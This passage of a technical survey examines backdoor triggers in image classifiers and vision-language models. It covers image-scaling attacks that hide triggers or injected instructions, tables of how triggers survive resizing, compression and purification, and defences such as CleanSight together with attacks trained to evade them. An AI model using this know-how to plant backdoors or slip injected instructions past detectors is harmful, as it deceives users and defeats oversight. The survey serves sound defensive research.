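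Quiring and colleagues found that both conditions can hold because the resampling method does not use all pixels equally. With nearest-neighbour resampling and a scaling ratio of 4.76, the attacker has to control only about 4% of the pixels, and the other 96% can still show the innocent picture. The attack becomes easier as the image is shrunk further.

Quiring and colleagues tested whether 36 people could spot the hidden picture. The participants usually missed it when OpenCV or TensorFlow shrank the images by a factor of more than five. They always spotted it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the wide kernels forced the attacker to change so many pixels.

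Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, applied the method to backdoors. They enlarged the 32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, to 256 pixels. Their trigger was a black square in one corner, hidden so that it appeared only when TensorFlow shrank the image back to 32 pixels. The attack success rate was almost perfect with 5% of the training data poisoned, and hiding the square did not lower it, whether they hid it only in the test images or in the training images too.

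The hiding left unusual noise in the corner, which a quick inspection would probably miss but a careful one might not. The poisoned training images also still had visibly wrong labels. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the labels look correct, because an entire picture of someone wearing the trigger is hidden inside a photograph of the person named on the label. Researchers have also used image scaling to poison data for lane detectors.

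An attacker who hides a trigger in training data does not have to hide it again when activating the backdoor. If the trigger looks like a real object, showing that object to a camera can activate the backdoor. Anyone checking a dataset should look at the images after resizing them with the same library, method and output size as in training, because a different resizing method may not reveal the trigger.

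Compression is an unreliable safeguard against backdoor triggers. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) saved attack images as JPEGs at quality 50. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 24% when it hid a whole picture, but only from 78% to 74% when it hid a small backdoor trigger. The smaller drop is partly due to training, because they fine-tuned the model on the compressed images and it could learn the trigger in its damaged form. A model trained on uncompressed images might respond to the compressed trigger less often.

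### Area resampling and its limits

Quiring and colleagues recommended area resampling because it uses every pixel equally. They also designed two attacks against it, one that slightly changed every pixel in a block and one that changed fewer pixels by a lot. Both produced the target image every time, but they overwrote so much of the large image that the hidden picture was always visible. Choosing the most favourable innocent image for each target did not conceal it.

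Area resampling protects against triggers hidden in a few influential pixels. It doesn't protect against openly visible triggers, such as a balloon or a large plain patch, because they survive it with little change.

However, the method is slower than nearest-neighbour resampling, and traces of an attack can remain and make the classifier give a wrong answer, even if not the one the attacker intended. Quiring and colleagues therefore proposed a filter that replaces each influential pixel with the median of its neighbours before resizing. It restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of attack images. Kim and colleagues object that changing the scaling method may cause compatibility problems in existing systems, and that filtering can reduce image quality.

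They preferred to detect attack images and reported 99.9% accuracy when they knew the attacker's algorithm. Small triggers are much harder to detect than whole hidden pictures. In the 2023 tests by Quiring, Müller and Rieck, earlier detectors performed close to chance on hidden backdoor triggers, while the best new one was about 90% accurate. It looked for the regularly spaced traces that altered pixels leave in the image. When the attacker suppressed those traces, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, and the trigger still worked on 77% of images.

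Blocking the original attack does not make resizing safe. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined scaling with adversarial examples and bypassed four of five defences, including the median filter. Area resampling was not among the five. Trail of Bits, which used scaling to hide written instructions from users of Google's Gemini and other products, advises against relying on the choice of resizing algorithm for protection. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the image the model receives.

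*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) supports that caution. Its attack used generated textured scenes containing words that a VLM could not read at 512 pixels but could read at 64. In a test of defences on 100 images, the attack succeeded on 68% without a defence and 67% with area resampling, probably because the words were part of the scene's coarse structure. Averaging removes the fine texture that disguises them, which helps reveal them.

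These images hid instructions rather than backdoor triggers, but a trigger made of coarse structure could pass through area resampling in the same way. The effect depended on extreme shrinking. In the main experiment, with 300 images and four commercial VLMs, the average success rate fell from 59% at 64 pixels to 18% at 128 and 6% at 336, the input size in the balloon example. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a detector that compares what a VLM reads at several sizes and rejects the image if text appears only in the small versions. On a separate set of 70 attack images, it cut the success rate from 61% to 24%, and it rejected none of the 70 matching clean images.

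## Testing digital triggers on image classifiers

Researchers developed the procedure for testing whether triggers survive image transformations on small image classifiers, mostly between 2020 and 2022. Those models are now dated, and the percentages measured on them don't carry over to a VLM, but the procedure does. The tester tries the trigger with and without a transformation, then repeats the test with a backdoor that the attacker has trained to withstand that transformation.

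### A patch that works only in its corner

Li and colleagues first tested a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. They trained two convolutional classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, with a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. The attack succeeded on every test image when the square stayed in that corner, but moving it by 2 or 3 pixels cut the success rate to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also cut the success rate sharply, while brightening them made no difference.

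Some of this sensitivity may come from how Li and colleagues prepared the data. They randomly shifted the clean images by up to 4 pixels before stamping on the square, so the square never moved. A developer who received already poisoned images would shift the image and the square together, and the model might then tolerate small shifts in the square's position.

A user who doesn't know where the trigger is can still move it by transforming the whole of every incoming image. Li and colleagues tried flipping images left to right, and also shrinking them by a few pixels and padding them back to 32 pixels with randomly placed black borders. They tested three attacks: BadNets with a black and white square, a blended attack with the same square at 20% opacity, and a clean-label attack with a faint, symmetrical trigger. The table gives the success rates on VGG-19. Li and colleagues later trained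 the "adapted" attacks to withstand the transformations.

| Attack | No transformation | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels and pad | Shrink by 4 pixels and pad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Blended | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Clean-label | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| BadNets, adapted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended, adapted | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
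| Clean-label, adapted | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

The number of possible positions helps explain the difference between the two reductions. Within the 32-pixel frame, a picture reduced to 28 pixels can sit in 25 places, while one reduced to 30 pixels can sit in only nine. In each case, only one place puts the square back in its corner, where the model was trained to respond to it, so this happens more often with the 30-pixel picture.

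The flip moves a square from the right-hand corner to the left-hand one, where the model never saw it during training. It had almost no effect on the clean-label attack because that attack's trigger is symmetrical, so the flipped picture contains the same trigger in the same place. The 4-pixel shrink made the same trigger nearly useless, so testing with only one of these transformations would give a misleading picture of how well the trigger survives processing.

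Flipping and shrinking images also weakened a trigger that was neither faint nor tiny. Li and colleagues tested a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern over the whole image that they had computed to mislead a clean model. Its success rate on VGG-19 fell from 100% to 3.6% after a flip and to 12.4% after the 4-pixel shrink. Colour changes had much less effect. Under the strongest changes to hue, contrast, brightness or saturation, all three attacks still succeeded at least 92% of the time on ResNet-34, presumably because the triggers kept most of their contrast.

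The flip lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point on each network. The 4-pixel shrink lowered it by 4.3 points on VGG-19 and 2.7 on ResNet-34.

### Training the backdoor on transformed images

The attacker's reply is to transform the poisoned images at random during training. Li and colleagues flipped them and shrank them by up to 4 pixels, which restored BadNets to 100% under every defence in the table. They write the training objective as an average over transformations:

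$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,D_{\text{clean}}\,\cup\,T_{\varphi}(D_{\text{poisoned}})}\;\ell\big(C_{\theta}(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are the same as before, plus φ, the random setting of the transformation *T*, such as whether it flips the image and by how many pixels it shrinks it. *T* changes the poisoned images but not their target label. The inner average is the ordinary training loss for one setting, and the outer average is taken over all the settings the attacker expects. Computing every combination would take too long, so Li and colleagues drew one random setting for a poisoned image each time they used it. For the survival tests, they also transformed the clean training images, as described earlier.

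The idea resembles expectation over transformation, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced. In that method, the attacker searches for a change to the image that works at many angles and distances. Here, the trigger is fixed, and training makes the model respond to many versions of it.

Li and colleagues used saliency maps to find out what had changed in the model. These maps mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the score for a label. On untransformed triggered images, these pixels lay around the trigger in both the standard and the adapted model. After the 4-pixel shrink, they moved to the pictured object in the standard model but stayed on the trigger in the adapted one.

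This evidence is weaker than it looks because each map was for the label the model predicted. When the trigger fails, the model usually predicts the object's true label, so the map naturally highlights the object. The maps therefore show which feature determined the prediction, but not why the standard model missed a trigger that had moved.

In a second analysis, Li and colleagues identified the internal channels that contributed most to the prediction for each of 100 test images. The standard model used much the same channels for shrunk and padded triggered images as for clean images, whereas the adapted model used much the same channels as for untransformed triggered images. This would be expected if the training had widened the range of inputs that activate a single backdoor, although this method also depends on the model's prediction.

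Even with the wider range, the success rate of the adapted attacks dropped steeply when the defender shrank images by more than the 4 pixels used in training. The defender can therefore use a stronger transformation, though this lowers accuracy further. Random variation also makes the trigger harder to learn. On VGG-19, the adapted clean-label attack succeeded on only 86.0% of untransformed images, down from 95.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to having too few poisoned examples.

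### Why a failed trigger proves little about the next one

The 1.6% attack success rate for BadNets after shrinking is accurate for that one backdoor, but it is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against the defence. The same square reached 100% once the attacker had prepared for the transformation. That result is also a lower bound, because a better attack may exist, but it is much more informative.

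Which figure matters depends on the question. An investigator who has a suspect model and its trigger can test directly whether the trigger survives the deployed system. A company deciding whether shrinking and padding will protect its service needs the figure for adapted attacks, because future attackers can read about the defence. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, note that adapting an attack is easy once the transformations are known. Keeping them secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker can train on a range of common ones.

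Research on adversarial examples had already reached the same conclusion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that anyone who proposes a defence must test it against an attack designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. The problem persists in newer systems. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that an attacker who optimised against the input transformations could largely bypass them.

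### Backdoors that survive compression

An attacker can prepare for JPEG compression in the same way. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on poisoned images together with compressed copies of them. They also added a term to the loss that penalises any difference between the model's features for the original and the copy:

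$$L=\ell(x_b)+\ell(x_c)+\alpha\sum_k \lambda_k\,\big\lVert E_k(x_b)-E_k(x_c)\big\rVert_2$$

Here *x_b* is a poisoned image, *x_c* is its compressed copy, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. *E_k* is the output of layer *k*, while α and the λs set the weight of the matching term. Xue and colleagues matched only the last one or two layers, because early layers respond more to the fine detail that compression damages. If the features match in these last layers, the model gives both versions the same label.

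The triggers were a noise pattern, a logo reading "TEST", and a pattern computed to excite particular neurons in the network. Before compression, every attack succeeded on at least 98% of images. The table gives the success rates after JPEG compression at quality 50 on CIFAR-10 and on VGGFace, a set of 224-by-224-pixel face photographs.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, compression-resistant | VGGFace, standard | VGGFace, compression-resistant |
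| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 6.6% | 98.8% | 11.5% | 81.8% |
| Logo | 85.6% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| Computed pattern | 54.7% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 99.7% |

Xue and colleagues summarise this as a rise from below 10% to above 97%, but those figures apply only to the noise trigger on CIFAR-10. The logo mostly survived compression without special training, as expected of a trigger with broad strokes.

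On CIFAR-10, compression had almost no effect on the resistant attack at quality settings above 30. On VGGFace, the attack's success rate stayed above 80% at settings above 50, but the noise trigger did poorly at settings below 50. Xue and colleagues consider this tolerable because an attacker would not compress the images so heavily. But the service that receives an uploaded picture may choose the setting.

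They also tested whether resistance to one format carries over to others. They trained with the noise trigger and JPEG copies alone, then compressed the test images with JPEG2000, which describes an image with wavelets instead of cosine waves, and with WebP, which is based on a video format. The attack succeeded on 68% of CIFAR-10 images and 66% of VGGFace images with JPEG2000, and on 72% and 69% with WebP. The standard noise trigger had succeeded on between 4% and 15% of images in these formats. Changing the image format would therefore weaken such an attack but not stop it.

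Two gaps make these results harder to interpret. Xue and colleagues compared their full method only with standard poisoning, so it isn't clear how much the matching term adds beyond training on compressed copies. More seriously, they compressed poisoned images but not clean ones, so traces of compression may have acted as a trigger, like the black borders in the padding example. Testing for this would require the false activation rate on compressed images without the trigger, which is missing.

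An image transformation can itself be the trigger. *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* (Duan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that JPEG compression activates, and *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes one activated by rotating the image to a particular angle. In models like these, a transformation meant to disable the backdoor could activate it.

In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) removed this shortcut by compressing both clean and poisoned images, as happens when a whole dataset is stored in a compressed format. The attack by Duan and colleagues then succeeded on only 27% of CIFAR-10 images. Attacks with nearly invisible triggers also became less effective. The success rate fell to 13% on a ResNet-18 classifier for one that hides its pattern in fine detail, and to 44% for one that slightly coarsens the colours.

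Li, Chen and Chen also note that earlier compression-resistant attacks usually require control of training, as the matching term does. They designed an attack for someone who supplies only data but controls how the images are compressed. The attacker preserves more detail in some regions than in others, and the model learns that layout as the trigger. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of images across four classifiers and three datasets. Resaving the images as JPEGs reduced success on a set of traffic signs to between 73% and 80% at quality 50, but only to about 97% at quality 90.

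### Why the ranking changes with the transformation

No single robustness score can describe a trigger, because an attack that resists one transformation may fail completely under another. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, compared four attacks on CIFAR-10:

- Input-Aware generates a different pattern for each image.
- WaNet warps the image slightly.
- One-to-N changes the pixel values in a small corner square by different amounts for different target classes.
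- M-to-N, their own attack, hides faint grey copies of ordinary training pictures across the whole image.

| Transformation | Input-Aware | WaNet | One-to-N | M-to-N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.3% | 99.9% | 87.4% | 99.8% |
| Flip | 74.3% | 76.3% | 57.9% | 97.2% |
| Rotation | 75.7% | 17.2% | 51.7% | 95.3% |
| Shrink and pad | 78.6% | 99.7% | 12.9% | 94.0% |
| Crop and enlarge | 81.7% | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.5% |
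| Blur | 70.6% | 12.2% | 80.6% | 85.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 1.7% | 0.6% | 68.3% | 47.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 57.7% | 44.8% |

WaNet ranks first for robustness to shrinking and padding and One-to-N ranks last, but the two swap places under JPEG compression. Hou and colleagues explain that One-to-N changes only a small area, whereas their own faint, spread-out triggers contain more of the fine detail that compression removes. That spread helps M-to-N under rotation and cropping, however, because its trigger does not depend on one spot.

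WaNet's failure under JPEG is surprising because compression barely changes the shape of a warp, so the model had probably learned to respond to something other than that shape. Warping also recalculates pixel values, which alters fine detail, and Li, Chen and Chen attribute WaNet's weakness under compression to the loss of this detail. The attack's 12.2% success rate under blur, which also removes fine detail, fits that explanation.

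The training data and the network also affect whether a trigger survives compression. When Li, Chen and Chen compressed the training images too, WaNet reached 51% on the type of network that Hou and colleagues had used, although with a different compression method. With the dataset and compression method unchanged, WaNet reached 78% on ResNet-18 but only 17% on MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for phones, so a survival rate from one architecture is poor evidence about another.

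Hou and colleagues' table needs some caution because they had no access to the original code for One-to-N and wrote their own version, which may be weaker. The One-to-N figures also cover four target classes, while the others cover only one, though M-to-N scored similarly with four. In a summary elsewhere in the paper, they rate an attack as strongly robust if it succeeds more than half the time, so One-to-N's 51.7% under rotation counts as strong. The summary leaves out JPEG, the only one of these transformations under which M-to-N falls below that threshold.

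Averages over several attacks can also mislead. *Lite-BD* (2026) tested five attacks against ten transformations on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Halving the image and enlarging it again reduced the average success rate most, and blurring and sharpening came next. Halving is therefore a sensible first test, but WaNet's results show that a test chosen by its average effect could fail badly against a particular trigger. Stronger transformations are not a general solution either. In tests on object detectors, *BadDet+* (2026) found that JPEG compression weakened the backdoor mainly at settings that already harmed ordinary performance.

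A backdoor can be detected when its trigger survives some kinds of image damage much better than others. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested backdoored models on images damaged in 15 ways, each at five strengths. Accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate for most kinds of damage, while the success rate on triggered images fell sharply under some kinds and barely changed under others. Their detector applies each kind of damage to an incoming image at increasing strength until the model's answer changes, and flags the image if the strengths required differ widely across kinds.

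## Testing digital triggers on vision-language models

Most of the classifiers in those tests were trained from scratch on images 32 pixels wide. A VLM takes larger images, and its encoder has usually been trained on a vast collection of photographs before the attack. An encoder trained on many blurred and compressed photographs may produce nearly the same features for a damaged trigger as for an intact one, which could help the trigger survive. But the encoder may also preserve too little of a faint pattern for the trigger to work.

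In tests so far, triggers on VLMs have often been harder to remove than triggers on small classifiers, but results vary widely with the model and task.

### Results across models and transformations

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5. They trained only the connector, on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and the attacker's target output was a fixed phrase. Four attacks come from research on classifiers: BadNets (a 30-pixel patch in the upper left), Blended (a cartoon cat at 20% opacity over the whole image), WaNet (a slight warp), and ISSBA (a different invisible pattern for each image, generated by a neural network). The other two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, are Lyu's designs for VLMs. They use a patch and insert the phrase into an otherwise normal answer.

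Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of cleaning an image before the model receives it:

- Blur mixes 30% of the original image with 70% of a heavily blurred copy.
- The spatial transformation flips the image, shrinks and pads it, and rotates it by up to 126 degrees in either direction.
- BDMAE covers parts of the image, looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings, and repaints them.
- SampDetox adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.
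- ZIP degrades the image, for example by blurring it, and uses a diffusion model to restore the lost content.

The table compares some of their results with those of two other papers. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) used a trigger made from the frequency content of another picture. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in the vision encoder, including one called BadVision. The last column gives performance on trigger-free images before and after the transformation. This is accuracy for VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and CIDEr for the captioning sets COCO and Flickr8k. CIDEr measures similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100.

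| Source | Model and test set | Trigger | Transformation | Attack success | Ordinary score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | Patch | Blur, 70% mix | 100% → 100% | 62.9 → 59.0 |
| Same | LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | Patch | Spatial, up to 126° | 100% → 82.8% | 62.9 → 56.5 |
| Same | LLaVA-1.5, COCO | Patch | Spatial, up to 126° | 99.2% → 31.3% | 135.7 → 130.6 |
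| Same | LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | ISSBA | Spatial, up to 126° | 98.8% → 100% | 65.5 → 9.4 |
| Same | LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | WaNet | Blur, 70% mix | 100% → 99.2% | 68.1 → 27.5 |
| Same | LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | WaNet | ZIP | 100% → 7.0% | 68.1 → 66.2 |
| Same | LLaVA-1.5, COCO | TrojVLM | ZIP | 100% → 89.8% | 126.0 → 123.5 |
| Same | InstructBLIP, VQAv2 | Patch | ZIP | 100% → 28.3% | 66.2 → 52.4 |
| Same | Qwen2-VL, VQAv2 | Patch | ZIP | 100% → 98.1% | 75.9 → 69.3 |
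| Prodhan and colleagues | InstructBLIP, Flickr8k | Frequency | JPEG, quality not given | 99.8% → 64.0% | Not given |
| Same | LLaVA, Flickr8k | Frequency | Blur, strength not given | 98.4% → 8.5% | Not given |
| Huang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, COCO | BadVision overlay | ZIP | 99% → 82% | 85.3 → 72.3 |

On a small classifier, a flip alone had cut a corner patch's success rate to about 1%. In the vision-language tests, the same kind of patch still worked on 83% of VQAv2 images after a flip, a shrink and a rotation, but on only 31% of COCO images with the same patch and settings. A trigger's survival rate on one task is therefore poor evidence of its survival rate on another, even for the same base model.

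The 100% success rate for blur in the first row does not carry over to real blur. The processed image contains 30% of the original, so a black and white patch keeps at least about 30% of its contrast, whereas an out-of-focus camera leaves no sharp copy in the image.

### When the transformation produces the attacker's answer

Two of the high success rates probably reflect false activations. After the spatial transformation, the ISSBA model produced the attacker's phrase on every triggered image, but its score on clean images fell from 65.5 to 9.4. Zhang and colleagues investigated such drops and found that the backdoored model often produced the attacker's phrase on clean images too, but they don't report how often. If it did so on most clean images, the 100% success rate is almost no evidence that the trigger survived.

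Blur had a similar effect on the WaNet model, whose clean score fell to 27.5. Because warping also softens fine detail, the model may have learned to respond to softness, which any blur would produce. WaNet's original training procedure guards against this shortcut by including randomly warped images with correct labels, but Zhang and colleagues turned that option off. A learned response to softness would also explain ZIP's success against WaNet, since ZIP's last step restores crisp detail. ZIP cut WaNet to between 2% and 7% on all four of their datasets, and no other pixel-based method came close.

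### Whether triggers work by drawing attention from the text

Zhang and colleagues argue that pixel changes mostly fail because the backdoor does not depend on low-level visual patterns. In their account, the trigger's visual tokens take attention away from the user's text, which they call attention stealing. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the one the model is producing. A language model computes them many times in parallel, in units called heads. For each head, Zhang and colleagues calculate

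$$S=\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}}\alpha_j}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{prompt}}\alpha_j}$$

where *α_j* is the attention that the newest token gives to token *j*. A high *S* means that the model is attending to the image at the expense of the user's text.

Zhang and colleagues found that *S* rises sharply on triggered images in the middle layers of the language model, and that for patch triggers, the tokens that receive the most attention lie over the patch. When they spread the attention evenly over all the visual tokens, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger's pixels were intact. They then built a defence, CleanSight, which flags images with unusual values of *S* and makes later layers ignore the visual tokens that receive the most attention. It cut the success rate of every attack in the main tests to below 5%, usually with little loss of ordinary performance. By contrast, deleting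 90% of the visual tokens at random left the success rate near 100%.

They also trained backdoors to avoid detection by keeping *S* close to normal or by spreading attention evenly over the image. CleanSight still reduced the success rates of these attacks to 7.4% or less.

The experiment that evened out the attention is better evidence than the one that deleted tokens, because it left the trigger's tokens available to the model. CleanSight may delete much of the image along with the trigger. By default, it deletes a token if any head gives it more than 0.0001 of its attention, and a head that divided its attention equally among LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens would give each about 0.0017.

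Even if attention stealing is real, it doesn't explain the purification results. The model computes attention from visual tokens, which come from the pixels, so a large enough change to the pixels must stop the stealing, as ZIP's effect on WaNet illustrates. With the patch trigger, ZIP left the backdoor working on 28% of images for InstructBLIP and 98% for Qwen2-VL, while CleanSight reduced both rates to zero. If both backdoors depend on attention in the same way, something else must account for the gap between 28% and 98%.

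In BadVision, the attacker trained only the vision encoder and attached it to a clean language model, which had therefore never learned to favour the trigger over the text. The attack still worked on 82 of 100 triggered images after ZIP was applied (95% interval 73% to 88%), so resistance to pixel changes evidently doesn't require a backdoor in the connector or the language model.

*Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, found that CleanSight's score separated triggered from clean images less well for TrojVLM than for BadNets. When one triggered and one clean image were picked at random, the triggered image had the higher score 85% of the time for TrojVLM and nearly 100% of the time for BadNets. TrojVLM's attack still succeeded on almost every image, so some triggers can apparently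 work without a large shift in attention.

A simpler explanation for the purification results is that a trigger survives when the encoder's features for the processed image still resemble those it produced for triggered images in training. Attention stealing would then happen later, between the encoder's features and the model's answer. To test this, researchers could compare the features before and after each transformation and check whether the size of the change predicts the drop in attack success.

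### Triggers made from frequencies

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (its amplitude) and a position (its phase). For the FreqDoor trigger, Prodhan and colleagues mixed some of a chosen picture's amplitudes into the target image and left its phases unchanged, so the image kept its visible structure. They trained the connectors of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and a version of LLaVA on data that was 40% poisoned.

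JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate to between 52% and 64% on all three models, for both Flickr8k and COCO. Prodhan and colleagues measure robustness as the share of the original success rate that remains. LLaVA on COCO scores highest, at 95%, because the attack had worked on only 55% of those images before compression. On Flickr8k, the attack's success rate on LLaVA fell from 98% to 53%, nearly the same final rate as on COCO.

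The models differed much more on blurred images. The attack still worked on about 75% of them with InstructBLIP and about 60% with BLIP-2, but on less than 10% with LLaVA. Prodhan and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also don't report the JPEG quality, the strength of the blur or the false activation rate on processed images, so we can't tell from these results how much compression the trigger tolerates.

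To find out which frequencies mattered, the researchers limited the test-time trigger to one band at a time without retraining the models. Coarse patterns alone activated the backdoor on 50% to 56% of images, while medium and fine patterns never exceeded 4%. This seems to fit the trigger's partial survival under JPEG, which preserves coarse patterns best. However, the medium-frequency version's mean squared pixel change was about 43 times smaller than the coarse version's, so it may have failed because it was weak rather than because of its frequency. A moderate blur also disabled the backdoor on LLaVA, which should not have happened if the backdoor depended only on coarse patterns.

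A stronger trigger can make up for some losses in attack success. When Prodhan and colleagues increased the other picture's share of the mix at test time, success on InstructBLIP rose from 84% to 94%, but the change was also more visible. An attacker who expects compression could increase the share in the same way.

### JPEG and poisoned encoders

Huang and colleagues tested JPEG compression on two backdoored encoders, but the results are harder to interpret because they were testing a detector, BackdoorIDS. It hides more and more of an image and measures how the encoder's features change. On a triggered image, the features barely change until enough of the trigger is hidden, and then they change sharply.

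The first encoder carried the BadEncoder backdoor, whose trigger is a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in a 32-pixel image. Detection stayed steady as JPEG quality fell and dropped only at quality 20, the lowest setting. The attack success rate did not rise when the detector missed those images, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the trigger had begun to fail. That is plausible for a large plain square, which has little fine detail to lose. In a separate test of the Drupe attack, the trigger worked on 90% of the images the detector caught but only 49% of those it missed.

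The second model was a CLIP encoder with a backdoor called BadCLIP, whose trigger is an optimised patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Below quality 40, the detector no longer recognised any triggered images. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine detail, but they don't establish whether the trigger or only the detector stopped working, so quality 40 is not a safe threshold for disabling this trigger.

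ZIP's effect also differed among the encoders. It cut BadEncoder's attack success rate from 99% to 16%, but BadCLIP's only to 48% on one architecture and 55% on another. Backdoors survived ZIP better in the models with larger images and more extensive pretraining, which is consistent with the VLM results. BadCLIP also optimises its triggers, however, so the encoders may not explain all of the difference. ZIP lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points in these three cases.

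### The range of attacks and the size of the patch

*BackdoorVLM* covers twelve attacks on two VLMs, with five goals that range from refusing to answer to describing a different picture. It shows broadly which triggers a VLM learns, but its main comparison does not test resizing, cropping or compression. The November 2025 version lists the lack of support for research on defences among its limitations.

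Even when images were not processed, many image triggers failed at a poisoning rate of about 1%. The blended picture, which did well on LLaVA-1.5, succeeded only 30% to 72% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, depending on the attack's goal. A faint wave pattern called SIG never succeeded more than 35% of the time on either model. *BackdoorVLM* takes SIG's failure as a sign that VLMs resist frequency-based triggers. FreqDoor's near-perfect results on Flickr8k contradict this, although the share of poisoned examples in its training data was about forty times as large.

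The patch in *BackdoorVLM* failed completely for some goals at the 1% rate, whereas Zhang and colleagues reached 100% success with a patch at that rate. *BackdoorVLM* placed its patch at random positions, while Zhang and colleagues kept theirs in the upper left, which is probably easier to learn. A model that does learn a patch at many positions should cope better with cropping and shifting, as the adapted classifier attacks did, but nobody has tested this on the benchmark.

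Several of the attacks combine an image trigger with a trigger in the user's text. For refusals and inserted messages, the text trigger alone worked almost every time and the image trigger alone never did. If such an attack survives JPEG compression, that isn't evidence that the image trigger survived, so a tester has to try each part separately first.

Comparing TrojVLM with another patch attack requires knowing the patch's size at the model's input. A 30-pixel patch in LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel input covers 0.8% of the image and touches about nine encoder patches. The same patch added to a photograph 640 pixels wide would cover 0.2% of the input after the photograph is padded and shrunk.

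### When the scene changes instead of the trigger

A trigger can fail even when all its pixels are intact, because the images containing it look unlike those in the poisoned training data, a mismatch called domain shift. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who doesn't know what images the user will have. They changed the training data and tested the backdoored model, OpenFlamingo, on ordinary photographs from COCO and Flickr30K.

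They made six versions of the training set. An image generator redrew the pictures in an expressionist or a realist style, and language models shortened or expanded the questions or the answers. To compare attacks, Liang and colleagues used a score that amounts to

$$\text{ASR-G}=\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{user}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attacker}}},\;1\right)$$

where the two rates are the success on the user's kind of data and on the attacker's. A score of 1 means that nothing was lost. (Their printed formula subtracts the rates in the wrong order, but the reported scores match this version.)

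The table gives attack success rates on COCO photographs for models trained on the redrawn pictures, with 5% of the data poisoned. Low-frequency is a trigger made of coarse patterns, and DualKey is a patch optimised to match the target text.

| Attack | Trained on expressionist images | Trained on realist images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Blended | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Low-frequency | 51.5% | 1.0% |
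| WaNet | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Input-Aware | 32.7% | 7.5% |
| DualKey | 97.4% | 39.9% |

BadNets did only slightly better on Flickr30K, at 13% and 23%, even though the patch was undamaged. When Liang and colleagues mixed some of the original pictures back into the training set, BadNets recovered, and it stayed effective with up to 90% of the images redrawn. They conclude that the model had failed to separate the patch from the artistic style around it. The result also depends on the model. On BLIP-2, the same patch scored 0.94 with one style and 0.01 with the other.

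Changing the questions also weakened some attacks, but Liang and colleagues tested this only with text triggers. Triggers made of unusual symbols still worked well, while one based on writing style did not. How differently worded questions affect visual triggers is still unknown.

Training on altered answers had the opposite effect, generally raising success rates. Input-Aware gained most clearly from shortened answers, and DualKey and WaNet from expanded ones, while the writing-style trigger remained ineffective. Liang and colleagues suggest that the clean content and the trigger compete to determine the output. For the three attacks that gained, a measure of image-text match fell more on clean examples than on triggered ones, so the training may have weakened the model's use of clean content and left the trigger with less competition. This is only a correlation. The altered answers also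 differed much less from the originals than the redrawn images did, so larger changes to the answers might not help the attacker.

The baseline test without image processing should use the kind of images that the deployed system will receive, so that the effects of domain shift are not mistaken for those of pixel damage.

### Dropping visual tokens to save computation

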